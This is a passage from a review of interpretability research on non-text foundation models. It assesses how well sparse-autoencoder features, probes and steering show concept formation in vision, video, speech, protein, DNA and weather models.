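$$h = \sum_g \sum_i w_{g,i}\, a_{g,i}, \qquad w_{g,i} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i w_{g,i} = 1 \ \text{ for each } g$$

where each group $g$ has a set of fixed points $a_{g,i}$, called archetypes. A concept is then a region of activation space. Along a direction, "more sand" can go on forever, but a weighted average can get no further than the sand archetype, and a bigger push takes the activation somewhere the network never goes in normal use. The evidence for this is preliminary. If it is right, strong steering is a poor way to test whether a model uses a concept.

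*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used SAEs from language models to make a rough count of the concepts each model represents in an image. It found about 5 active features per image for CLIP, 8 for I-JEPA (another picture-only model) and 9 for DINOv2. The picture-only models did not have fewer active features than CLIP, though this method can count only concepts that text covers.

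Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) combined the two kinds of model in *CFM*. They took CLIP's patch activations, smoothed them across patches that DINO treats as similar, and trained an SAE on the result. They named each feature with the label whose text vector was closest to the feature's direction in CLIP's shared space. They report that the features were highly consistent, based on five raters' judgments of each of about 1,000 features. The automatic naming is convenient, but it gives every feature a label even when none of the available labels is right.

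### Whether people can tell what the features mean

Much of this evidence depends on researchers looking at the images that activate a feature most strongly and deciding what the feature means. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how well other people could do this. They tested six vision transformers. Four were foundation models (CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3), and two were supervised models trained to predict category labels (ViT-S and ViT-B). ViT-B is the same size as the foundation models, and ViT-S is smaller.

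In earlier studies of this kind, participants could do better than chance without knowing what a feature represented. They looked at images that activated the feature strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it. Colin and colleagues reran this test but replaced the strong images with ones from the middle of the range, which carry almost no information about the feature. Guessing would give 50%, but participants scored 60.0% on features from one model and 53.6% on features from another, because they could often work out what the feature was not about and eliminate an answer. Correcting for these different baselines reversed the published ranking of the two models.

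The new study gave participants no answer options to eliminate. Colin and colleagues trained an SAE on each model's last layer, with 7,680 features (3,840 for ViT-S), and fitted an ImageNet classifier on top of each model. They took one image from each of 559 broad classes and selected the three features that contributed most to the classifier's answer for that image. This gave about 500 to 1,300 distinct features per model. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image designed to activate it as strongly as possible, nine real images that activated it strongly, and heatmaps of where in those images it was active.

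Then came one of two tasks. In the pointing task, participants clicked on the part of a new image where they expected the feature to be active. Suppose the click lands on a spot hotter than a fraction $p$ of the new image's heatmap, and the heatmap's average value sits at fraction $p_\mu$. The score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

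so a click on an average spot scores 0.5 whether the feature covers a small patch or half the image. If the average sits at 0.70, a click at 0.94 scores 0.9 and a click at 0.35 scores 0.25.

In the writing task, participants described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The plausibility measure used CLIP to compare the description with close-up crops of the nine images. Mismatched descriptions and images score about 0.19, and actual scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35. The agreement measure used a sentence-embedding model to compare different people's descriptions of the same feature. After quality checks, 377 participants and about 13,400 responses remained.

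| Model | Learned from | Pointing (×100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Category labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | Category labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv3 | Pictures alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| DINOv2 | Pictures alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

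All four foundation models scored below ViT-B on pointing, plausibility and agreement. Training on captions made no consistent difference. CLIP, which was trained on captions, and DINOv3, which was not, both scored just under 80 on pointing. SigLIP, also trained on captions, and DINOv2, trained without them, both scored about 71. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, even though they located them worst and described them least consistently.

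The ranking holds up fairly well. When Colin and colleagues trained a second SAE on each model and kept only features that appeared in both, the pointing scores moved by at most 3.3 points. When they rescored the clicks with a different kind of heatmap, ViT-B stayed on top, but its lead over DINOv3 fell from about six points to 1.4, and ViT-S dropped below both DINOv3 and CLIP. So the claim about models of matching size is reasonably safe, but the small supervised model's apparent lead depends on the choice of heatmap.

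Colin and colleagues call DINOv3 the encouraging exception, because it is among the most capable models in the set and its training explicitly promotes local features. It is only a partial exception. It beat DINOv2 by nearly nine points on pointing, but people's descriptions of its features were hardly more plausible, and it still trailed ViT-B. Locality does seem to matter, though. Colin and colleagues measured it on each heatmap $x$ of $n$ pixels with

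$$H(x) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert x \rVert_1 / \lVert x \rVert_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

where $\lVert x \rVert_1$ is the sum of the pixel values and $\lVert x \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. On a four-pixel heatmap, $(1,0,0,0)$ gives 1 and $(1,1,1,1)$ gives 0. Average locality had a rank correlation of 0.91 with pointing scores and 0.99 with plausibility. Models whose sense of broad similarity matched people's (a buffalo is more like a spider than like grass, say) also tended to have clearer features.

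These results do not support the idea that better models form clearer concepts. Pointing scores had a rank correlation of −0.48 with ImageNet accuracy and −0.54 with accuracy at outlining objects. Neither correlation is statistically significant, but with six models only a very strong one could be, so a moderate link in either direction remains possible. Roland Zimmermann and colleagues had earlier compared nine models and also concluded that more capable models are not necessarily easier to interpret.

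This is a problem for the "no miracles" argument, which holds that a network's internal structure should match the world better as its predictions improve. A defender could say that the match did improve but people can't recognize it. Colin and colleagues similarly suggest that foundation models may develop "superhuman" features, which suit the task but make little sense to a human observer. Those are the features that would interest anyone hoping to use image features for scientific discovery, but the study has no way to distinguish them from muddled ones.

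The way Colin and colleagues chose features may also have favored the supervised models. They kept the features that mattered most for classifying ImageNet images, and the supervised models had learned from category labels. If DINOv2's clearest features are the ones it uses for depth or boundaries, this procedure would rarely pick them.

### Physics in video models

A model trained on video can learn how things behave as well as how they look. VideoMAE is trained to fill in the missing pixels of clips that have a large share of their patches hidden. Meta's V-JEPA 2 instead predicts an internal representation of the missing patches, which should favor features for motion over fine visual detail. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) probed both kinds of model for intuitive physics. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) extended the comparison to LTX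 Video, which generates clips by removing noise step by step, and probed it at several stages of that process.

Alam (2026) tried to both read and shift such a representation in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*. Alam used IntPhys, a set of computer-generated clips. Half of the 360 labeled clips are physically possible. In the others, an object vanishes behind a screen and reappears somewhere else, jumps from place to place, or passes through another solid object. Alam trained linear probes on each of VideoMAE's 12 layers to separate the possible clips from the impossible ones.

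The best probe, at layer 5, was right 70.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probe at layer 0, the first layer, reached 69.8%, so most of the information the probe uses is available almost immediately. The probe may be detecting something simpler than physics, such as the abrupt visual change when an object jumps. Testing an untrained copy of the network would help show how much of the 70% is due to training.

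For steering, Alam took the probe's weights $w$, scaled them to length one to get $v = w/\lVert w \rVert$, and added $\alpha v$ to every patch's activation. At $\alpha = 5$ the probe rated the test clips impossible with probability 1.0, and at $\alpha = -5$ with probability near 0. This looks dramatic, but the probe's new output is

$$\sigma\big(w \cdot (h + \alpha v) + b\big) = \sigma\big(w \cdot h + b + \alpha \lVert w \rVert\big)$$

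so pushing an activation along the probe's own weights has to raise the probe's score, whatever the direction means to the rest of the network.

Alam also injected the direction at each layer in turn. Injections at layers 0 to 5 changed the probe's answers and injections at layers 6 to 11 had no effect, which Alam takes as evidence that the physics representation sits at layer 5 or earlier. But the probe always read from layer 5, and a change at a later layer cannot affect an earlier one, so injections after layer 5 would have had no effect for any direction in any network of this kind. The results from layers 0 to 4 are more informative, because those changes had to pass through further layers before reaching the probe and were partly preserved. The shift that reached layer 5 had a cosine similarity with the intended direction of 0.38 after an injection at layer 0 and 0.72 after one at layer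 4.

Alam's probe directions for physics and for left-right motion were 90 degrees apart, and those for two of the physical principles were 86 degrees apart. Alam takes this to mean that the model represents them separately. However, almost any two unrelated directions in 768 dimensions are close to perpendicular, so badly estimated probes could give similar angles.

The more basic limit is that Alam used only the part of VideoMAE that produces activations, and left decoding the altered activations into video for future work. Nobody yet knows whether the steered model would fill in a clip with a ball rolling through a wall. By the tests set out earlier, VideoMAE has a recoverable property that looks like physical plausibility, but there is no proof that the model uses it.

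### Sound

Speech models allow the same comparison between training with and without text. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 6,144 features on every encoder layer of two speech models, OpenAI's Whisper and HuBERT. Whisper is a speech recognizer trained with supervision on 680,000 hours of multilingual speech. HuBERT learns from speech without transcripts by predicting the labels that an earlier version of HuBERT assigned to hidden stretches of audio.

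Whisper and HuBERT both had features for laughter, sighs and sneezes. HuBERT had one for whispering, with an F1 of 0.6. Neither had a reliable feature for animal sounds or breathing. Aparin and colleagues also tested phonemes, the units of sound that distinguish one word from another. Features in the last layer identified the right phoneme in 92% of short slices of audio for Whisper and 89% for HuBERT, which was trained without transcripts. The scoring was lenient because about 50 features are active at once and a slice counted as correct if any of them had the right label.

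These concepts were spread across many features. To erase the spoken letter "A", Aparin and colleagues had to delete 1,152 features, or 19% of the dictionary, though the other vowels stayed recognizable until more than 27% were deleted. Concepts are less spread out in text models, where researchers have removed a concept such as a person's occupation by deleting only tens of features.

The best evidence that a model uses its features comes from experiments on Whisper's tendency to detect speech in recordings that contain none. Adjusting 100 features cut the rate of these false detections from 37% to 11%, while the word error rate on real speech rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%. Tripling the strength of the adjustment eliminated nearly all false detections but raised the word error rate to 98.4%. Unlike the VideoMAE result, this effect appears in the model's own output.

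The two models shared few features. In the last layer, only 180 of one model's 6,144 features had a counterpart in the other that was active on mostly the same audio. By comparison, two SAEs trained on HuBERT from different random starts shared 3,164 features. Aparin and colleagues attribute the mismatch between the models to differences in training data and goals.

*Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* (2025) trained SAEs on the music generator MusicGen, and *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) mapped SAE features of audio models to pitch, loudness and timbre. Loudness raises the same problem as vorticity in a weather model, because a short program can compute it directly from a recording.

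### Are photographs free of human concepts?

The models trained only on images or video received no words, but people had chosen their training data. Liu and colleagues trained their DINO model without the captions in their data, but on images that people had chosen to publish with a description. VideoMAE learned from Kinetics-400, a collection of clips of human actions. The SAEs for the image models learned their dictionaries from ImageNet, which people had sorted by category.

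Framing matters because DINO is trained to produce matching outputs for two crops of the same picture. Photographers usually put one main subject in the frame, which in effect marks out the object for the network. Both crops are then likely to contain parts of the same object, such as a dog, and the network learns to group those parts together. With frames from a camera swinging on a strap, many pairs would match part of a dog with a piece of fence.

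The DINO results are therefore good evidence that a model can form everyday concepts without language, but much weaker evidence that it can form them without human influence. The evidence from speech is weaker still on the second point, because speakers produce phonemes on purpose so that listeners can tell words apart, and HuBERT recovered categories that people had already put into the sound.

Photographers control only part of what ends up in a picture, however. Someone who photographs a dog doesn't choose how light falls on its fur, or that it hides the fence behind it. Depth, boundaries and the persistence of hidden objects are therefore better candidates than "dog" for concepts that a model could learn from the world alone. DINO has features for depth and boundaries. The evidence that VideoMAE represents hidden objects is a probe that is right 74% of the time. A cleaner experiment would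 train on images that nobody composed, such as footage from a fixed street camera, although a person would still have chosen the camera's location.

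## Models trained on protein and DNA sequences

Human choices shape protein sequences less than they shape photographs. A protein is a chain of amino acids, often a few hundred long, made from 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists write the chain as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and public databases contain billions of these strings. The sequences are products of evolution, so a model trained only on them cannot inherit its concepts from human language.

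### Training on hidden amino acids

Most protein models learn by filling in blanks. At each training step the model receives a sequence $x$ with the amino acids at a random set of positions $M$ hidden, and gives each possible amino acid a probability at each blank. Training reduces

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i \in M} \log p(x_i \mid x_{\setminus M})$$

where $x_{\setminus M}$ is the visible part of the sequence. A model that gave all 20 amino acids equal probability would score about 3.0 per blank, using natural logarithms. One that gave the right answer a probability of one half would score 0.7.

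These models are designed as language models. ESM-2, the Meta model that most of the studies below examine, is a transformer trained much as Google's BERT is trained on English text, with amino acids in place of words. Researchers call it a protein language model, but nobody wrote its training data for a reader. People did choose which organisms to sequence, though their choices matter less for ESMC, a larger model that the nonprofit research organization Biohub (2026) released in May. Its training set has about 2.8 billion sequences. According to Yoo's talk on the model, *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*, about 94% of them come from two large collections of environmental DNA. Researchers build such collections by sequencing whatever DNA is in a sample of soil or water, without picking out individual proteins.

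The training objective doesn't refer to a protein's shape, but knowing the shape makes the blanks easier to fill. Suppose positions 10 and 200 touch in the folded protein, and a positive charge at one attracts a negative charge at the other. A mutation that reverses one charge may ruin the protein unless a second mutation reverses the other. Across related species, the two positions tend to have opposite charges, though which one is positive can vary. A model that has learned this can use position 200 to fill in position 10.

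There is good evidence that protein models learn which amino acids are close together in the folded protein. Transformers compute attention weights, which set how much each position in a sequence draws on every other. According to the review *From conservation scores to language models*, up to 63% of the high-confidence attention weights in some protein models connect such pairs, compared with 1.3% expected by chance. The review adds that this match doesn't prove the models rely on structure for their predictions.

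Yoo describes a probe that uses ESMC's attention weights to predict which amino acids at least 24 positions apart are in contact. The probe was trained on only 20 proteins and tested on 20,775 others. For a protein of length $L$, the score was the share of the probe's $L$ most confident predictions that were correct. A simple probe can hardly learn the rules of folding from 20 examples, so most of the information must already be in the attention weights in an easily readable form. The score also rose with model size and training computation, which suggests that the models learned this information during training.

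### Matching features to a protein database

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, looked for a wider range of concepts in the smallest version of ESM-2, which has six layers of 320 neurons. They worked as follows:

1. They trained an SAE on each layer, with 10,240 features in place of the 320 neurons. Every amino acid in a protein then has its own set of feature strengths.
2. They took 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database in which curators record what biologists know about each protein, such as which stretch binds zinc.
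3. They converted each feature's strength to active or inactive and computed its F1 score against every concept.
4. They counted the features that scored above 0.5 for some concept on two separate sets of proteins.

Simon and Zou changed the usual F1 score because many features were more specific than the labels. One feature was active at only two positions in tyrosine recombinases, enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. The label covers a region hundreds of amino acids long, so the feature had perfect precision but a recall of 0.011 and an F1 of about 0.02. They instead calculated precision by amino acid but recall by region, counting a region as found if the feature is active anywhere in it. This raised the feature's score to 1.0. The change is sensible, but a high score no longer shows that a feature covers the whole region its label describes.

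| In the best layer | Single neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Number available | 320 | 10,240 |
| Number matching a concept | 46 | 2,309 |
| Share matching a concept | 14% | 23% |
| Different concepts matched | 15 | 143 |

The count of 2,309 is the one in the review. The 2024 preprint had 2,548, with the same figures for neurons and concepts.

The SAE has 32 times as many features as the model has neurons, which accounts for much of the gap between 2,309 matching features and 46 matching neurons. The shares that matched, 23% and 14%, are much closer. The better evidence for the SAE is that its features matched 143 different concepts, while the neurons matched 15. When Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights, an SAE of the same kind produced no such matches, so a larger dictionary alone doesn't explain them.

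Many of the features seem to divide a concept in ways that make biological sense. For example, three neighboring features matched the label for TonB-dependent receptors, barrel-shaped proteins in the outer membrane of some bacteria. One was active almost only for these receptors (F1 of 0.998). The other two, with F1 scores of 0.793 and 0.611, were also active for other barrel-shaped proteins. Keeping only the best match for each label would have missed the model's features for barrels in general.

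### Missing annotations and steering

A feature with a good label can help find missing annotations in a protein database. If a feature is active at the same motif in 50 proteins and curators have recorded the motif in 49, the last protein may be missing an annotation. Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025) automated this idea in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features* and identified at least 491 missing labels in CATH, a classification of protein structures.

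This is a better test than the F1 score in one respect, because researchers can check a feature's predictions that aren't in the database. F1 counts these predictions as false positives, so incomplete records make good features look worse than they are.

Simon and Zou also tested whether ESM-2 uses its features. They changed the strength of chosen features at some amino acids, and the model's predictions shifted in interpretable ways, including at amino acids whose activations they had left alone. The effect therefore passed through the rest of the network to the model's own output, unlike the shift in Alam's probe of VideoMAE. This is evidence that the model uses these features, but it doesn't show how many of the 2,309 it uses.

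Laboratory results provide a check that doesn't go through the model at all. In deep mutational scanning, researchers make thousands of mutated versions of a protein and measure how well each one works. A protein model can predict the outcome from its probabilities at position $i$:

$$\text{score} = \log p(x_i = \text{mutant}) - \log p(x_i = \text{original})$$

A very negative score means that the mutation is improbable given the rest of the protein, and so probably harmful. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* looked for the reasons behind such predictions, using SAE features that matched annotations such as "ATP binding site". It found that proteins lost more function in laboratory tests when a mutation silenced a feature at more positions. The features were learned without the laboratory data, so they track something that matters to the protein as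 well as to annotators. However, the result is a correlation and doesn't show whether the model's scores depend on these features.

### General features and family features

Proteins in the same family descend from a common ancestor and have similar sequences. A model could do well at filling in blanks by recognizing the family and recalling its usual amino acids. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the running total that ESM-2's layers add to, and concluded that the model represents a protein with a mixture of generic features and features specific to one family.

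The mixture of generic and family features matters for the test of abstraction. A generic feature passes because it is active for a similar structure in unrelated proteins, while a family feature might be little more than a stored template. Simon and Zou cite evidence that protein models mostly learn which amino acids evolve together, and little of the physics of folding. If that is right, one would expect family features.

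Adams and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE features to predict a protein's heat stability and its location in the cell. The probes picked out sequence patterns that biologists already knew to affect these properties. Some features that helped the predictions had no known function, and the researchers could only propose hypotheses about them.

*Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations* (Gujral, Bafna and colleagues, 2025) identifies features tied to terms in the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes and proteins do. MIT News reported that these features most often encoded protein family and certain functions, including several metabolic and biosynthetic processes.

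Related proteins often do the same job, so a feature labeled with a function may only be responding to a protein family. Comparing unrelated proteins that work the same way could separate the two. For example, the digestive enzyme chymotrypsin and the bacterial enzyme subtilisin cut other proteins with the same arrangement of three amino acids, but they evolved it independently and fold quite differently. A feature active at that arrangement in both would be responding to the chemistry rather than the ancestry.

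The Scientist's *Researchers Decode How Protein Language Models Think, Making AI More Transparent* quotes a commentator who groups the Gujral study with similar papers from around the same time. The papers' agreement supports the method, but it is weaker evidence that different models form the same concepts, because Simon and Zou, Adams and colleagues and several others studied versions of ESM-2.

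### A dictionary with 16,384 labels

Biohub has published the largest set of named features for a protein model. Its main SAE is trained on activations from layer 60 of 80 in the largest ESMC model, which has 6 billion parameters. Biohub chose that layer because representations about three quarters of the way through the model tended to be the most useful for other tasks. The SAE has 16,384 features, 64 of which are active for each amino acid.

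Biohub's *ESMC Interpretability and the ESM Atlas* reports finding 16,384 features that organize protein biology across every level of complexity, but the researchers chose that number. Biohub's *ESMC Sparse Autoencoders* lists dictionaries with between 8,192 and 131,072 entries. It explains that a small dictionary may have one feature for all metal-binding sites, while a larger one may have separate features for zinc fingers, iron-sulfur clusters and calcium-binding loops. The number of features therefore depends on the dictionary and the layer, and does not give a fixed count of the concepts in ESMC.

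Labeling 16,384 features by hand was impractical, so the team automated the job with GPT-5, OpenAI's language model. According to Yoo, the system collects the Swiss-Prot proteins that activate a feature most, along with their known functions and structures. It then proposes a description, checks it on other proteins and revises it. For each feature, it produces a summary, a list of example proteins and a note on where in the sequence the feature is active.

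The labels themselves, which Biohub published as *ESMC SAE Features*, vary a good deal in sharpness:

- Feature 0 is active mainly at the Nudix box, a short acidic motif that holds a magnesium ion in a family of enzymes. It occurs in about 2% of the proteins in UniRef90, a large sequence database.
- Feature 7 is active at every seventh amino acid in coiled coils, which are long helices that wind around each other. Their structure repeats every seven positions, so the feature marks one position in the cycle.
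- Feature 9 has a label that covers collagen repeats, helices that cross membranes, and loose stretches rich in proline and glycine. It occurs in about a quarter of the proteins.

Feature 9 may track a property these structures share, such as regular repetition. It could equally have several unrelated meanings that its label combines into one sentence. As with the automatic naming in *CFM*, every feature gets a label whether or not one fits, and fluent wording can make a poor fit hard to notice.

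Checking descriptions on new proteins shows that they capture more than the particular examples they were based on. In a similar check in *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the descriptions and then to predict how strongly each feature would respond to new proteins. Over 1,200 features, the median correlation between predicted and actual strength was 0.72, which, when squared, corresponds to only about half of the variation.

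An accurate label is not evidence that ESMC uses the feature, and it does not show that the feature covers the same cases as the biologists' category. ESMC did not learn its features from language, but GPT-5, which labeled them, learned from human writing about proteins and was given human annotations as part of its evidence. It will therefore tend to describe an unfamiliar pattern as a variety of a familiar one.

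In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested the features without relying on their names. They took 4,868 microbial enzymes from 161 subclasses of the standard classification of enzyme reactions, and trained a simple classifier on the 64 strongest features in each protein. It chose the right subclass for 78.9% of the test enzymes, compared with 57.3% for a classifier that used only the three-letter runs in each sequence and 80.5% for BLASTp, a tool that searches for the most similar known sequence.

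BLASTp's score shows how much of the task is recognizing relatives. In a harder test, Hu and colleagues removed a whole subclass from training and had the classifier predict only which of seven broad types of reaction an enzyme carries out. It was right 47.7% of the time with the ESMC features, compared with 26.6% for the three-letter runs and 14.3% for guessing. The features thus keep some of their meaning in unfamiliar kinds of enzyme, but accuracy depended heavily on the type of reaction. It was 68.3% for hydrolases, which split molecules with water, and 22.6% for isomerases, which rearrange them. Hu and colleagues did not include ESMC's raw activations among these baselines, so the comparison measures the information ESMC has learned, not what the SAE added.

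### Features in structure predictors

Structure predictors compute the positions of a protein's atoms from its amino acid sequence. Developers train them on experimentally measured structures, so a feature for a helix, for example, is less surprising in a structure predictor than in a model trained only on sequences. ESMFold allows a closer look because it builds the structure from the activations of ESM2-3B, a protein language model.

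*Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained SAEs on that base. Some were Matryoshka SAEs, named after the Russian nesting dolls. Where an ordinary SAE rebuilds the activation $h$ once, a Matryoshka SAE has to rebuild it several times, from the first $m_1$ entries, then the first $m_2$, and so on:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j} \Big\lVert h - b - \sum_{i \le m_j} a_i \phi_i \Big\rVert^2$$

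The earliest dictionary entries are used in every reconstruction, so they work best when they represent general features, while later entries can add detail. This suits proteins, whose structure has levels, from short helices to whole domains. It also partly solves the problem of dictionary size, since one dictionary can include both a broad feature for metal binding and a narrow one for zinc fingers.

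The Matryoshka SAEs performed as well as or better than two standard kinds when the researchers put the reconstructed activations back into the model and measured how well it still filled in blanks and predicted structures. This check is useful because an SAE that discarded information the structure predictor needs would make its predictions worse. The paper also reports steering features to control properties of the predicted structure, though steering changes only the prediction, not how a real protein with that sequence would fold.

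In Biohub's newer system, the structure predictor ESMFold2 takes the activations of the language model ESMC as its main input. Yoo reports that ESMFold2 becomes more accurate as ESMC's training is scaled up. So a model trained only to fill in blanks supplies much of what a structure predictor needs.

### DNA

DNA sequences use four letters, compared with 20 for proteins, and most of the human genome does not code for proteins. A DNA model must also handle much longer sequences. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) examined HyenaDNA, a small model that reads the human genome one letter at a time, in stretches of 32,000. The paper trained an SAE on the third layer and compared the features with chromosome 14's transcription factor binding sites, which are short stretches of DNA where proteins attach to switch genes on or off.

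Binding sites are a good target biologically but a weak test of what a model has learned. The labels came from JASPAR, a collection of the DNA sequence patterns that each protein prefers, and a short program can search a genome for such patterns. As with vorticity on a weather grid, a match could therefore show little more than that the property is recoverable. Whether a protein binds at a site also depends on the surrounding DNA and the cell type.

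Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, is a much larger model that learned to predict the next letter in genomes from all branches of life. Its developers trained an SAE on it and found a feature, number 19,746, associated with prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. A prophage is a more abstract concept than a binding site because it can be tens of thousands of letters long and has no single defining sequence.

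*LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tested how well the feature generalizes across genomes. In some genomes it was active in the right places, but in others it was noisy throughout or active at points unrelated to prophages. The researchers then grouped its active positions into regions and scored these with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect result. The feature averaged 0.636, and a classifier trained on Evo 2 to find prophages averaged 0.680. That is impressive for a single feature that no one trained to find viruses. But because its results were uneven, it only partly passes the abstract test, and a few clean examples would have made it look more reliable than it is.

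*Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (ICML 2026) compared Evo 2's SAE features with the model's raw activations on 55 tests of concepts from the human genome. The SAE features did better on 42 of the tests, with an F1 above 0.7 on 26 of those 42. Features from intermediate layers were the most interpretable.

The raw activations come from the same trained model, so the 42 wins show that the SAE makes the model's information easier to read, but not that training put the information there. The raw activations may also contain the remaining concepts in a form that the SAE represents badly, so 42 out of 55 is not a count of the concepts Evo 2 has.

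In the paper, an SAE trained on a mixture of species recovered features of the human genome better. A plausible reason is that Evo 2 represents a gene's parts in a similar way across related species, so the other genomes provide more examples of the same features. Longer stretches of DNA also helped. The first result bears on how the model handles evolutionary descent, but neither result shows how it arranges species relative to one another.

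### Whose concepts the scores reward

Almost every result so far relies on a list of concepts biologists have already named, so the scores miss any other features the model has. Fewer than 20% of the features in *InterPLM* matched a Swiss-Prot concept. The rest might be known biology that the list omits, real patterns that nobody has named, or artifacts of the SAE. Simon and Zou found that at least one cluster of unmatched features reflects known biology, because it responds to glycosyltransferases, a large and well-studied class of enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules.

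Some of the lists are also short. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, the main database of short functional motifs in complex organisms had only about 350 entries in 2025, because finding each one takes laborious experiments. If curators doubled the list, the number of "interpretable" features in ESM-2 might rise without any change to the model.

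The objection weakens claims about how much of a model matches human concepts. It weakens the evidence for the matches themselves much less, because ESM-2 was not trained on the annotations. Some checks also use no annotations. Silberg and colleagues took proteins from environmental samples that nobody had annotated and tested whether the places where a feature was active had similar three-dimensional structures. They did for 615 of the 10,240 features, or about 6%. That share is modest, but a feature could be meaningful without marking a consistent shape, for example if it tracked a region with no fixed structure.

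Interpreting unnamed features is still slow. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* found features that pointed to amino acids not previously known to stabilize nanobodies, small fragments of antibodies. Experts had to interpret the features by hand, and the amino acids are still only candidates. If laboratory tests confirm them, they will be better evidence of concept formation than matches to Swiss-Prot, because no human concept could have guided the search.

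### Whether sequences are a kind of text

Success on proteins and DNA is also limited evidence about models in general, because these data resemble text. Both consist of strings from a small alphabet, and evolution copies and recombines useful pieces, much as writers reuse words and phrases. Zinc fingers, for example, occur in thousands of proteins. Reusable parts that are absent from most inputs favor superposition, and SAEs are designed to find such parts. Air pressure varies smoothly across a map and has no alphabet, so SAEs might fail on models of such data even if they work well on sequence models.

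*Emergence of Biological Structural Discovery in General-Purpose Language Models* suggests that the resemblance between language and protein sequences is more than superficial. It reports that a small version of GPT-2, fine-tuned only to recognize English paraphrases, could tell whether two proteins share an ancestor with about 84% accuracy. The tasks are similar because related proteins often have the same shape even when their amino acids differ, much as paraphrases have the same meaning in different words. However, if the related proteins in the test had visibly similar sequences, the model could have succeeded through a general ability to compare strings, and the result would be little evidence that it had learned anything about biology.

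Some language models may also have been trained on protein sequences. In *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, Tu (2026) found that recent Claude models could predict the next amino acid from the beginning of a little-studied bacterial protein, but not when the sequence was shuffled, and concludes that their training included large numbers of protein sequences. Biological concepts in such a model could come from the sequences or from textbooks, so models like ESM-2, which was trained only on protein sequences, are much better evidence on whether concepts require human language.

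That evidence holds despite the resemblance to text, because people did not design proteins to be made of parts, and the model had to learn the parts from unlabeled strings. But the resemblance means that proteins and DNA add less variety to the sample of data types than their subject matter suggests. Other foundation models are trained on gene activity in single cells, which is less like text because each input is a set of measured amounts with no natural order.

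Protein models are a better test of concept formation than models of text or photographs in one way, because a laboratory can measure a protein's shape with X-rays. When a probe trained on 20 proteins finds contacts in thousands of others, its score therefore measures agreement with the positions of atoms rather than with annotators' judgments.

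## Models trained on weather and particle-physics data

Weather models and particle-physics models learn from physical measurements, which have no alphabet. GraphCast is the most closely studied of them. It takes two states of the atmosphere six hours apart and predicts the state six hours after the later one:

$$X_{t+1} = X_t + G(X_t,\ X_{t-1})$$

Here each $X$ lists quantities such as wind, temperature and humidity across the globe at 37 pressure levels, and $G$ is the network, which predicts the change. A forecast takes three stages:

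1. An encoder transfers both states from a fine grid to the mesh of 40,962 points and gives each point a list of 512 numbers.
2. In each of 16 layers, every point combines its own numbers with messages from the points it connects to, and adds the result to its running total.
3. A decoder turns the final numbers into changes on the fine grid.

For a ten-day forecast, GraphCast takes its own output as input and repeats the process 40 times.

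### Why continuous fields are a harder test

A hurricane doesn't have exact boundaries, unlike a protein motif, which begins and ends at particular amino acids. Each point in the weather model's mesh covers about 12,500 square kilometers, so a large storm spans many points, and a feature for it has to activate at new ones as the storm moves.

SAEs also suit cyclones, which are usually absent, better than temperature and pressure, which are present everywhere. And many weather concepts are short calculations on the input, as vorticity is. An atmospheric river, for instance, is a narrow band of very moist moving air. Meteorologists measure its strength by the vapor it carries,

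$$\text{IVT} = \frac{1}{g}\sqrt{\Big(\int q\,u\,dp\Big)^2 + \Big(\int q\,v\,dp\Big)^2}$$

where $q$ is humidity, $u$ and $v$ are the two wind components, $p$ is pressure and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. *GraphCast* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, notes that these are all quantities it predicts.

### Daily rhythms and the untrained network

MacMillan and Ouellette trained SAEs on layer 8, halfway through the network. Their main dictionary had 4,096 entries, eight per neuron. They first looked for features with regular cycles, and found that the features' average activity over the globe varied with peaks at periods of 12 hours, a day, six months and a year. The 12-hour and six-month periods arise because a feature active in daylight or in winter is active again half a cycle later, when the other side of the planet has daylight or the other hemisphere has winter. One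 feature followed the belt of heavy rain near the equator. Another was active over the rainforests of the Amazon, Africa and Indonesia during the day.

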